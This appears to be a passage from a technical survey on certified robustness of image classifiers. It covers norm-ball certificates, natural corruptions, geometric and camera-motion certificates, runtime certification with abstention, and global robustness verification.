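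Certified balls also contain images that no camera would produce. An L∞ ball of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10 contains up to 10^3780 images, of which at most 17 are uniform brightness changes. Nearly all the others add noise that varies from one pixel value to the next. The verifier has to prove that the network's prediction stays the same for every image in the ball, so a network can fail to get a certificate because of a pattern that no lens or weather would create.

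### Certified models on corrupted images

The arithmetic only shows what the certificates cover, so experiments are needed to learn how certified models behave outside the balls. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) tested smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 simulated corruptions at five severity levels. They computed a new certificate for each corrupted image and averaged the L2 radii, counting wrong answers as zero. The table gives some of their results for a classifier with standard noise training and σ = 0.25.

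| Images | Average certified radius | Change from clean |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | |
| Gaussian noise | 0.448 | −3% |
| Brightness | 0.439 | −5% |
| Snow | 0.394 | −15% |
| Defocus blur | 0.380 | −18% |
| Motion blur | 0.338 | −27% |
| Fog | 0.187 | −59% |
| Contrast | 0.137 | −70% |

Brightness changes had little effect, even though most of them would take an image far outside its original ball. A change with a large norm can therefore still affect the model only slightly. The losses were greater on ImageNet, where the average radius fell from 0.600 on clean images to 0.256 across all corruptions, and to 0.155 for the group containing weather, brightness and contrast.

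Sun, Mehra and colleagues attribute the weakness to the noise used in training. Gaussian noise is a fine speckle, whereas fog and contrast alter broad areas of an image. To test this, they added wave patterns of L2 size 4 to the images, one frequency at a time. The average certified radius stayed high for fine patterns but was always below 0.3 for broad and medium ones.

Part of the fall for fog and contrast comes from the choice of measure. Halving the contrast of every image halves the distances between images, so even a classifier that recognised low-contrast images perfectly would have decision boundaries half as far away, and its certified radii would have to shrink. Sun, Mehra and colleagues argue that these corruptions are not too difficult, because other networks remain accurate on them, but accuracy, unlike a radius, doesn't have to fall when contrast does.

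Better training recovers some of the loss, and most of the gain came from penalising the network for answering noisy copies of an image inconsistently. This penalty alone raised the average radius from 0.363 to 0.439 on CIFAR-10-C and from 0.256 to 0.395 on ImageNet. The researchers' own method, FourierMix, trains on images with altered broad and fine patterns. Combined with a more elaborate consistency penalty, it reached 0.460 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.397 on ImageNet.

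### Where norm robustness helps

Norm robustness helps most clearly against random noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images have the same cause. A flat decision boundary shows the connection. By the smoothing formula from the first section, it lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from an image, where p is the share of noisy copies that stay on the image's side. With σ = 0.25, a boundary at distance 0.25 gives an error rate of 16%, and one at distance 0.5 gives 2.3%. On CIFAR-10, noise of this strength has a typical L2 size of 13.9, so nearly every noisy copy lies far outside a ball of radius 0.5. Moving the boundary further away still helps because only a small part of the noise points towards it.

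Training against small attacks can also improve accuracy on common corruptions. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained networks on adversarial examples of different sizes and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. A standard network classified 74.5% of the corrupted images correctly. Training at an L∞ radius of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but training at 8/255 lowered it to 73.8%. The best result from training against L2 attacks was 83.4%. Average accuracy improved in all four groups of corruptions (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), although accuracy on two individual corruptions, fog and contrast, fell.

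The choice of radius helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that L∞ adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on corrupted images, especially those altered by fog or contrast changes. Kireev's team point out that such studies used published robust models without adjusting the training radius. A larger radius lowers accuracy on uncorrupted images, which also lowers accuracy on corrupted ones. Even with a well-chosen radius, the gain can be small. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the best L2 adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%.

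Networks with certificates at large radii lose more accuracy. The bound-propagation network in the first section that has a certified accuracy of 35.8% at 8/255 classifies only 53.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The undefended network of Kireev and colleagues classifies a larger share of corrupted images correctly.

Training on one corruption may not help with another. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), training an image model further on blurred ImageNet pictures improved its accuracy on new blurred pictures but had little or no effect on its accuracy on noisy ones. Training on noisy pictures also had little or no effect on accuracy on blurred ones.

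### New photographs and real weather

Simulated corruptions are edits of the original test images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) also used unedited photographs from new sources when they tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. One source was ImageNetV2, a new test set whose creators tried to reproduce ImageNet's original collection process.

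Models that are more accurate on the original test set tend to be more accurate on the new one. To separate this effect from robustness, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the new set from its accuracy on the original. They define a model's effective robustness as its actual accuracy on the new set minus the predicted accuracy.

Robustness to norm-bounded attacks had almost no correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = −0.05). The correlation for simulated corruptions was also weak, at 0.24. Training on much more data sometimes helped, but even the best such model lost 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, compared with an expected loss of 8.6. These figures come from models available in 2020, and the relationship could be stronger among newer ones.

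Norm-robust models did better on video. Taori and colleagues took a frame from each clip and looked for the neighbouring frame on which the model did worst. On two video datasets, the norm-robust models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points, meaning that their accuracy fell less than expected between neighbouring frames. But their accuracy also started lower, and on the worst frames they were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate than standard versions of the same network, ResNet-50.

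Results were more favourable on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, where one model trained against norm-bounded attacks scored 22.7 points above its predicted accuracy and 5.7 points above a comparable model without that training. Norm robustness can therefore help with changes far outside any certified ball, though its effect varies greatly with the kind of change. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compares 55 ImageNet models and finds a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness among models with the same architecture.

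Experiments on road signs show a similar pattern in bad weather. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, trained small networks to recognise 14 types of sign and tested them at five levels of snow and rain. In the heaviest rain, a standard network was right 57.9% of the time, compared with 54.0% for one trained against L∞ attacks of 8/255. A network trained with AugMix, which mixes hand-designed image edits, was right only 29.7% of the time, although Kireev and colleagues had found AugMix highly effective on CIFAR-10-C.

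The best methods in this study used a generator, a network trained to add realistic weather to an image. During training, the researchers adjusted the generator's settings to find weather that misled the classifier. This raised accuracy in the heaviest rain to 62.8% with training on severe weather and to 70.2% with training on milder weather. The comparison favours these methods because their training used information about the kind of change in the test, and the norm-based training did not.

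Ordinary brightness changes can cause serious errors in uncertified models. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) tests two standard networks on images of bowel tissue. One of them, ResNet-18, was 90.68% accurate on clean images, but the paper's robustness score for it was as low as 62.84% under brightness changes. The network with higher clean accuracy was not consistently more robust.

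### Certificates for rotation, translation and scaling

A certificate can cover a natural change if its region is defined by that change. For rotation, the verifier checks every angle θ between two limits. The possible images form a one-parameter curve, whereas a CIFAR-10 norm ball allows changes in 3,072 independent directions.

To find a pixel's value after a rotation, the computer rotates its position back into the original image and blends the values of the nearest pixels there. This blending is called bilinear interpolation. As θ changes, the result rises and falls irregularly, so verifiers enclose it between two straight lines. The method DeepG constructs the lower line in three steps:

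1. Calculate the pixel's value at a sample of angles, and fit a line that lies below all these values but as close to them as possible.
2. Find a Lipschitz constant L for the gap between the pixel's value and the line as the angle changes.
3. Divide the angles into small intervals and calculate the gap at each midpoint. Within an interval of width w, the gap can be at most Lw/2 smaller than at the midpoint, so lower the line enough to allow for this.

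Suppose the gap between a pixel's value and its lower line can change by at most 0.1 per degree, and the angle intervals are 0.2° wide. If the gap is not negative at any interval's midpoint, lowering the line by 0.01 keeps it below the pixel's value at every angle. The upper line is raised in the same way. A standard verifier then uses the lines for all pixels as its input bounds. These bounds still include some images that no rotation produces, but splitting the angles into shorter ranges reduces the number of such images.

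In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) replaced DeepG's slow optimisation and repeated splitting with formulas that run in parallel on graphics processors. Their version, Super-DeepG, is as precise as DeepG and up to 526 times faster. It also handles translation, scaling and shearing, and produced certificates on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, for networks without special geometric training. The team, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, aims to verify networks that detect runways during landing.

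The proof covers images that a computer rotates by the stated formula. A rotated camera takes a new picture, with new noise and with real scenery in the corners that the formula fills with black. Someone using the certificate for a real camera has to show that these differences don't matter.

#### Smoothing over the transformation

Randomized smoothing can also cover a transformation by randomising its settings. For brightness, the smoothed classifier adds the same random amount to every pixel value in a copy of the image, instead of separate noise to each. If these amounts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the certified range is again σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, the answer is certified for brightness changes of up to 0.47, nearly half the pixel range. An L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 covers brightness changes of only up to 0.009.

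This range is much larger because the proof covers only one direction of change. The proof also assumes that two brightness changes in a row have the same effect as their sum. This assumption fails when part of a camera image becomes completely white, because darkening the image afterwards doesn't restore the lost detail.

Digital rotations break the same assumption, since each rotation blends neighbouring pixels again. TSS, a method that Linyi Li and colleagues published in 2021, certifies norm balls around many rotated copies of the image, then proves that the image at every angle in between lies inside one of these balls. It reached a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30° in either direction. Small balls can therefore help certify a large natural change, because the rotated images form a one-parameter curve, which takes far fewer balls to cover than the whole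 input space.

#### Invariance by design

Some models are built so that certain transformations of the input don't change their output. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, prove that such a model's certificate extends to every transformed copy of its certified ball. They work with sets of points in space, such as laser scans. If translation doesn't change the model's output, only the movement left after subtracting the points' average movement counts towards the radius.

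For example, suppose two points on a line are at 0 and 1, with a certified radius of 0.1. Moving them to 5 and 6.1 is a change of length 7.1. Subtracting the average movement of 5.05 leaves −0.05 and 0.05, a change of length 0.07, which the certificate covers. Ordinary image networks don't have this exact invariance to rotation, because rotating a picture recalculates its pixels and moves some of the scene out of the frame.

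### Certificates for camera motion

When a camera moves, the perspective changes in a way that rotating or scaling the image doesn't reproduce. Durand and colleagues certify robustness to such changes for flat objects, such as road signs and runway markings. A formula called a homography converts each point's position in one view of a flat surface to its position in another. The formula depends on up to six changes in the camera's pose, three in position and three in angle.

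The proof follows the same steps as DeepG but bounds the pixel's value with several straight lines on each side instead of one. The main complication is that a homography divides by a number related to depth. The method has to account for the possibility that this number reaches zero, in which case the pixel's value could jump and no Lipschitz constant would exist. A turn of angle ψ to the left or right moves the centre of the picture by f tan ψ pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 300, a one-degree turn moves it by about five pixels.

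Durand and colleagues report bounds up to 7% tighter than those of earlier work and running times up to 89% shorter. When they applied the method to networks from the verification competition, they found systematic vulnerabilities to changes in perspective. They also found weaknesses in a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible.

The method assumes an ideal pinhole camera with known lens distortion, a flat object and an unobstructed view as the camera moves. If the camera only rotates in place, the object doesn't have to be flat. The certificate doesn't cover changes in light or weather, which often accompany a change of position.

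### Certificates for changes learned from examples

Snow and lens flare have no simple formula like the one for rotation. In 2020, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter proposed learning the set of possible changes from pairs of original and altered images. A generator g takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, and returns an altered image. The certificate has to cover

g(x, z) for every z with ‖z − z₀‖ ≤ δ,

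where z₀ stands for a typical alteration. This is still a norm ball, but it contains settings of the generator instead of pixel values.

Haoze Wu and colleagues developed a way to verify such sets in 2022. The generator and the classifier form one network that takes z as input and returns a class, so a verifier can bound its output over the ball of settings. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a benchmark of this type, with a generator that shears MNIST digits.

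Certificates have so far covered only small learned changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports verification results for the first 100 test images that a standard classifier got right. With 20 minutes per image, the verifier certified 76 of them for shearing at δ = 0.1 but only 4 at δ = 0.2. Some of the other 96 may be robust, since the verifier may have run out of time.

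The guarantee also depends on the generator. If the generator can't produce the heaviest snow a camera will record, the certificate doesn't cover that snow. If it produces unrealistic images, the verifier has to prove robustness for those as well. Unlike an angle in degrees, δ has no physical meaning until someone compares the generated images with real ones. A later section covers how generators can also be used in proofs that a model's output is correct.

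### Certificates for a shift of the whole distribution

Another kind of certificate bounds how far a model's overall accuracy can fall when its inputs change, but proves nothing about any particular image. For example, the images might move an average distance of ε while keeping their true classes. The smallest average distance that images must move to turn the original distribution into the new one is called the Wasserstein distance between them.

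Ordinary certificates already give a simple bound on accuracy after the shift. If the average distance is ε, at most a share ε/r of the images can move by more than r. All the others stay within the radius r, so the model still classifies them correctly if it was right about them and had a certificate at that radius. With A(r) for the certified accuracy at radius r on the original source, this gives

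accuracy after the shift ≥ A(r) − ε/r.

The smoothed CIFAR-10 model in the first section has a certified accuracy of 61.4% at an L2 radius of 0.5. If images move by 0.05 on average, its accuracy stays at or above 51.4%, apart from sampling error. But brightening every image by 10% moves each one by up to 5.5. At that distance, ε/r is 11 and the lower bound on accuracy is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

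Measuring the shift by the size of the transformation avoids this problem. In 2022, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved bounds based on this measure for changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation, using a classifier that randomises the same transformation. The user still has to know how large the shift will be. No such transformation turns the original ImageNet test set into ImageNetV2, because the new photographs show different objects. The bounds therefore do not cover this kind of shift, for which Taori and colleagues found that norm robustness helped least.

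### Norm balls as a minimal test

Defenders of norm balls can reply that nobody meant them to describe natural variation. Ian Goodfellow, who helped to introduce the norm-ball test, later wrote with Gilmer and colleagues that he and his original co-authors had intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and had hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. The test is easy to evaluate because an image very close to a labelled one almost always has the same label, so researchers can test a model on huge numbers of new images without asking people to label them.

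The norm ball is a sound minimal test because if a change too small to see alters a classifier's answer, at least one of the two answers is wrong. But passing or failing this test is only weak evidence of whether a classifier is robust to natural changes. Taori and colleagues found that standard models that small attacks could easily fool were often more accurate on new photographs than norm-robust models.

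Gilmer and colleagues also found that solutions to the toy problem didn't carry over well. They took a leading MNIST defence, which had withstood many attacks at an L∞ radius of 0.3, and changed only the background around each digit. People could still read the digits, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused errors, with a median of six attempts needed to find one. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes only limited transfer between robustness to attacks and robustness to random corruptions. Its subject is the safety of machinery, and it treats attacks as mainly a security concern outside that subject.

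The other defence is that a norm ball models an attacker, who can choose patterns that no camera would produce. The model fits an attacker who controls the pixels directly, starts from a given image and must keep the changes small. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where attackers would need undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and people who stream films illegally crop or re-film them because their viewers don't mind visible changes. Gilmer and colleagues also call these norms a poor proxy for what people see, yet Cullen and colleagues cite their paper to support the claim that the size of a certified ball is a reliable proxy for how detectable an attack is.

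An attacker may not need to alter an image. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. The certified network with 53.7% accuracy on ordinary images would misclassify nearly half of them.

Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about how to weigh these errors. He argues that test conditions should resemble actual use, including how often an attacker is present, and that errors matter more if attackers can find and repeat them easily. For a rough calculation on CIFAR-10, suppose an undefended network is right on 95.1% of ordinary images and on none that an attacker has altered, and that all errors are equally bad. The certified network at L∞ radius 8/255 is right on 53.7% of ordinary images and at least 35.8% of altered ones. It is guaranteed to make fewer errors overall than the undefended network only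 if more than 54% of inputs come from attackers who stay within that radius. The certified network at 2/255 is right on 79.2% of ordinary images and at least 65.1% of altered ones, so its threshold is 20%.

The toy problem of certifying norm balls has been more successful as a source of proof methods than as a model of natural variation. DeepG and the camera-motion certificates pass their pixel bounds to verifiers built for norm balls. TSS places such balls along the path of a rotation, and the method for learned changes certifies a ball of generator settings. In each case, the researchers had to specify the natural change separately before using these tools to prove anything about it.

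## Certifying each new input and robustness across the whole input space

Certificates for test images almost never cover a new photograph. A system can instead compute a certificate for each image it receives. Another approach is a guarantee about every pair of nearby inputs, anywhere in the input space. A model that answers only when it has a certificate also satisfies a useful guarantee of the second kind.

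### Certificates computed in use

The developers first choose a radius r, usually the largest change they expect an attacker to make. For each image that arrives, the system then:

1. runs the model to get an answer;
2. tries to prove that the answer stays the same throughout the ball of radius r around the image;
3. returns the answer if the proof succeeds and abstains if it fails.

When the system returns an answer, the user learns that the answer is stable within r, though it may still be wrong. When it abstains, the user needs a fallback, such as having a person look at the image. Some abstentions are unnecessary, because a certifier can fail to prove that a stable answer is stable.

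Certification time depends heavily on the method. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, timed several methods on the CIFAR-10 test set. Their Lipschitz method certified the whole set in 0.4 seconds, while randomized smoothing took over ten hours, or 3.7 seconds per image. To keep up with a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, a method would have to certify each picture in about 0.03 seconds.

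*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) uses the size of the radius to decide which inputs to trust. It reports that correctly classified inputs had much larger radii than misclassified ones, including adversarial examples. But an attacker can look for a wrong answer with a large radius. Cullen and colleagues argue that the only reliable information for a user is the absence of a certificate. They also recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, since an attacker can use a radius to learn the minimum distance to a different answer.

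### Images that an attacker may have altered

When an attacker alters an image, the system receives only the altered version. It gives both versions the same answer if the certified ball around the altered image contains the clean one. Since the clean image is unknown, the proof has to cover every image that could have been the original.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* calls this set of possible originals the inverse ball. For a norm ball, the inverse has the same shape and size, because the distance between two images is the same in both directions. For other kinds of change, the inverse can differ. If an attacker can only insert words into a text, the proof must cover the texts that result from deleting words. If an attacker can only brighten an image, the proof must cover darker images.

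An attacker who can't change the answer may still be able to force an abstention. The two-pixel classifier from the first section has a certified radius of 0.36 at the picture (0.8, 0.6), so a system that requires a radius of at least 0.2 answers. But an attacker can move the picture 0.2 towards the decision boundary, which reduces the radius to 0.16 and makes the system abstain.

The clean image therefore needs a certified radius of 2r to guarantee an answer under attack. The CIFAR-10 model of Hu and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at L2 radius 36/255 and 68.6% at 72/255. With r set to 36/255, it answers correctly on at least 68.6% of test images under any attack within that radius. On a further 13.1%, it answers correctly without an attack, but an attacker may be able to make it abstain.

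### Cheaper proxy certificates

Smoothing runs the model thousands of times on every image, including the many that nobody has altered. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes replacing most of this work with a proxy, a quick test that occasionally approves an answer it shouldn't. The proxy adds noise to the image once, runs the model and approves the answer if its score is above a threshold λ.

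The developers set λ using a calibration set of 200 to 500 unlabelled images. They run the full smoothing certificate on each one. Images with a certificate can't cause a false approval, so the developers count only those without one whose noisy copies the proxy would approve. With n calibration images, they choose the lowest λ for which

(1 + count) / (n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

Here α is the false-approval rate they accept, and σ is the noise strength. The 1 is added to count the next image as a false approval, to be safe. The limit on the right is lower than α because an attacker may make approval more likely. With α = 5% and σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14 and 0.4% for a radius of 0.5.

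The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of future images will both have their answer changed by an attacker and be approved by the proxy. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| L2 radius | Smoothing certifies | Proxy approves | Measured false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% |

The proxy test takes one run, compared with 1,950 for the smoothing certificate. Both methods also need 50 runs to choose the answer, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51. If the system uses the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image, it approves 72.4% of images at radius 0.14 and needs 829 runs on average.

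Larger radii require a larger calibration set. For a radius of 0.75, the limit is 0.08%, but with 500 images the left-hand side can't fall below 0.2%. A variant that uses up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image can reach this radius. With a vision transformer, it approved 38.9% of images, compared with 59.8% for smoothing.

The 5% is a share of all images, including those the proxy rejects, so at radius 0.14 the guarantee allows an attacker to change up to 8.9% of approved answers. The rate may also be higher for some classes. The guarantee assumes the clean images come from the same source as the calibration set.

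The system is also vulnerable to repeated attempts because it draws new noise each time. If an altered image has a 5% chance of approval, an attacker who submits it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it approved at least once. The paper suggests using the system where some errors are tolerable, such as in auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate.

### Why nearby inputs can't always get the same answer

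The simplest global version of robustness applies the local definition to every input at once. For every x and x′ in the input space,

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies f(x) = f(x′).

Only a constant classifier can be robust at every input. Suppose a picture of a frog is gradually blended into a picture of an aeroplane. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so 32 equal steps keep every change within 8/255. If the classifier is robust to changes of that size everywhere, each picture must get the same label as the one before it, so the aeroplane gets the same label as the frog. The same argument works for any two images and any ε above zero, though a smaller ε needs more steps.

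The argument assumes that the input space is connected, meaning it has no gaps too wide to cross in steps of ε. If the definition applied only to real photographs, such gaps might exist, and a useful classifier could satisfy it. Yang and colleagues measured gaps between classes in standard datasets. But Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, point out that restricting the definition to meaningful inputs requires a formal description of them, which generally doesn't exist.

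### Global robustness with abstention

Leino and colleagues solve this by letting the model abstain. Their model is globally robust if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it gives both the same answer or abstains on at least one. A path from the frog to the aeroplane must then cross a band of abstentions at least ε wide.

A system that certifies each image at radius ε/2 as it arrives satisfies this definition. If it answered "frog" for one image and "aeroplane" for another within ε of the first, the image halfway between them would lie in both certified balls. The underlying classifier would then have to call that image both a frog and an aeroplane, which is impossible. With smoothing, this argument can fail because there is a small chance that a certificate is false.

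This guarantee covers the whole input space, even though nobody computes a certificate until an image arrives. A model can be globally robust without being useful, for example if it always abstains or always predicts the same class.

#### A Lipschitz bound and a margin

With a Lipschitz bound, the system can check each answer by comparing two numbers. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) bound how fast the gap between two class scores can change. They multiply together the largest stretching factor of each layer except the last, then multiply the product by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer.

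For example, suppose the two earlier layers stretch distances by factors of at most 1.5 and 0.8, and the last layer's weights are (1, 0) for "frog" and (0.4, 0.8) for "aeroplane". The weights differ by (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. The gap between the two scores can therefore change by at most 1.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 per unit of distance the input moves.

To certify a radius of 0.25, the system requires a gap of more than 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.3. With scores of 2.0 for "frog" and 1.6 for "aeroplane", the gap is 0.4 and it answers "frog". With scores of 2.0 and 1.8, it abstains. The gap is above 0.3 for any image the system labels "frog" and below −0.3 for any image it labels "aeroplane". These gaps differ by more than 0.6, so the two images must be more than 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5 apart. With more classes, the system checks the gap between the winning score and every other score.

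For an ordinary network, the bound is usually far too large to be useful. Leino and colleagues calculated a bound of about 12 million for a standard CIFAR-10 network. They then trained a network with an extra class for abstaining, which was never the correct label. This training penalised steep changes in the scores and brought the bound down to 15.8. They also proved that if local Lipschitz bounds can certify a finite set of points for one model, there is another model that gives those points the same answers and can certify them with a global bound. The proof doesn't show that training will find that model.

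Every certificate depends on the same few constants, so one wrong constant can invalidate all of them. Tobler and colleagues found such an error in the software that Leino's team had released. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an MNIST network and doubled those in the next, which left the network's outputs essentially unchanged. The software then calculated constants that were far too small and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at L2 radius 1.58. Tobler's team found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images the software had certified.

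Because of a second error, the program certified any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that calculates with exact fractions, and used the program verifier Dafny to prove that it certifies only robust outputs. The proof assumes the network computes with exact numbers, so it does not cover rounding errors in the network itself.

#### How often current models abstain

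Lipschitz papers usually report ordinary and certified accuracy, which together bound how often a model would abstain. Hu and colleagues report 92.7% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. The model would abstain on the 11.0% of images that it classifies correctly but can't certify. It may also abstain on images among the 7.3% that it gets wrong, so the total is between 11.0% and 18.3%. The table applies the same calculation to their other results.

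| Images | L2 radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 11.0% to 18.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% | 24.1% to 31.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 36.9% to 44.2% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 15.8% to 58.8% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 18.6% to 77.6% |

The ImageNet ranges are wide because the models misclassify many images, and the published figures don't show how many of those images have certificates. The proxy study gives an exact figure for its smoothed ResNet-50, which fails to certify 29.9% of images at radius 0.14, close to 36/255.

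### Verifying global robustness for confident answers

Researchers have also tried to prove global robustness for networks without a built-in Lipschitz bound. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) restricts the property to confident answers, since inputs near a decision boundary usually get low confidence. Confidence here is the probability the network assigns to its chosen class. The verifier joins two copies of the network and checks what happens when they receive slightly different inputs.

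*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of global robustness. In the asymmetric version, if the network is confident about one input, every input within ε of it must get the same answer. In the symmetric version, two inputs within ε of each other must get the same answer only if the network is confident about both. For a system that abstains at low confidence, the symmetric version is enough and matches the definition of Leino and colleagues.

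A one-input classifier shows the difference. It gives one class a score of x and the other a score of 0, so it has 75% confidence when x is 1.1 or −1.1. Inputs that it confidently assigns to different classes are therefore at least about 2.2 apart, and the symmetric property holds for ε = 1.5. The asymmetric property fails because −0.4 is within 1.5 of 1.1 and is assigned to the other class, though with low confidence.

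The main difficulty is bounding how much the two copies' outputs can differ. If two inputs each range from 0 to 1, subtracting their ranges gives a difference of up to 1, even if the inputs never differ by more than 0.1. Athavale and colleagues' verifier, TwoSafe, tracks the difference itself through every layer. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the set of input pairs into parts that overlap, so that it doesn't miss two nearby inputs on opposite sides of a split.

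| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Largest change per input | Confidence above | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 60% | Proved, 1 s | Proved, 2 s |
| Particle types | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 80% | Timed out | Proved, 58 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 60% | Timed out | Proved, 6,914 s |
| Human activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 90% | Timed out | Proved, 11 s |
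| Human activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 60% | Out of memory | Counterexample, 11 s |

Earlier tests of this kind of verification had used networks with at most 15 ReLUs, so this is a large advance, but the networks are still tiny compared with typical image classifiers. The ACAS Xu proof also covers only a box in which three of the five inputs have narrow ranges. The activity network, which uses measurements from wearable sensors, was trained in a way that tends to make verification easier.

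The same confidence threshold can mean different things for different networks. Doubling every score leaves a network's answers unchanged but raises its confidence in all of them. A network that satisfies the property at a 90% threshold can therefore violate it after the doubling.

#### Image networks

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen verified small image networks, with 20 to 2,077 neurons, on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measure confidence as the margin between the top score and the next. Their verifier searches for the lowest margin above which a given type of change never alters the answer, rather than checking a threshold chosen in advance. It starts with a range that contains this margin and narrows it until it finds the exact value or reaches the three-hour time limit.

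The table gives average results for three MNIST networks. The thresholds are percentages of the largest margin any input can produce. The last column gives the largest margin of any image in the dataset, also as a percentage of that maximum.

| Network | Change | Threshold | Highest in dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 neurons | Brightening by up to 0.25 | 28% | 29% |
| 100 neurons, adversarial training | L∞, 0.05 | 57% to 58% | 73% |
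| 100 neurons, adversarial training | L∞, 0.1 | 80% to 81% | 73% |
| 550 neurons | L∞, 0.05 | 23% to 44% | 30% |
| 550 neurons | L∞, 0.1 | 49% to 59% | 30% |
| 550 neurons | Rotation by 10° | 80% to 81% | 30% |

At an L∞ radius of 0.1, the average threshold for both networks tested is above the margin of even the most confident digit in the dataset, so the guarantee, though true, typically covers no MNIST image. A single vulnerable input anywhere in the input space can raise the threshold, even if it looks like noise. Local certificates avoid this problem because each one only has to cover the inputs around a given image.

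### Confident answers far from any photograph

Global robustness doesn't require a model to abstain on inputs unlike its training data. In a linear classifier, some of the largest certified radii belong to images that don't resemble any photograph. Suppose half of the 3,072 pixel values have a weight of +1 and half have a weight of −1, and the decision boundary passes through mid-grey. In the highest-scoring image, every value with a positive weight is 1 and every other value is 0. This image may look like random speckle, but its certified L2 radius is 27.7.

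Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen found a similar gap in trained networks. In their 20-neuron MNIST network, the largest margin over the whole input space was 45 on average, while the most confident image in the dataset reached 29% of that. Requiring a large margin therefore does not exclude unfamiliar inputs. The gap was smaller in the adversarially trained network, where the most confident image reached 73% of the maximum.

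In 2019, Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved that multiplying almost any input to a typical ReLU classifier by a large enough number brings the classifier's confidence as close to 100% as desired. The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded, but it shows that a network's confidence doesn't necessarily fall as inputs get farther from the training data.

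#### Certified detection

One remedy is to combine the classifier with a separate estimate of how familiar an input is. Alexander Meinke and Hein developed a system of this kind in 2020. It compares two densities, one concentrated around the training images and one spread more widely. If p and q are the values of these densities at an input, and the classifier has K classes and confidence c, the combined confidence is

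(pc + q/K) / (p + q).

With ten classes and p equal to 1% of q, the system's confidence can't exceed 10.9%, even if the classifier's own confidence is 100%. Both densities depend on distances from fixed centres, so the system can bound their ratio throughout a ball. It can therefore prove, without analysing the network, that every image in a ball around a noise image gets low confidence. Photographs of unfamiliar objects are harder to detect this way, because they may be as close to the training images as photographs of familiar ones.

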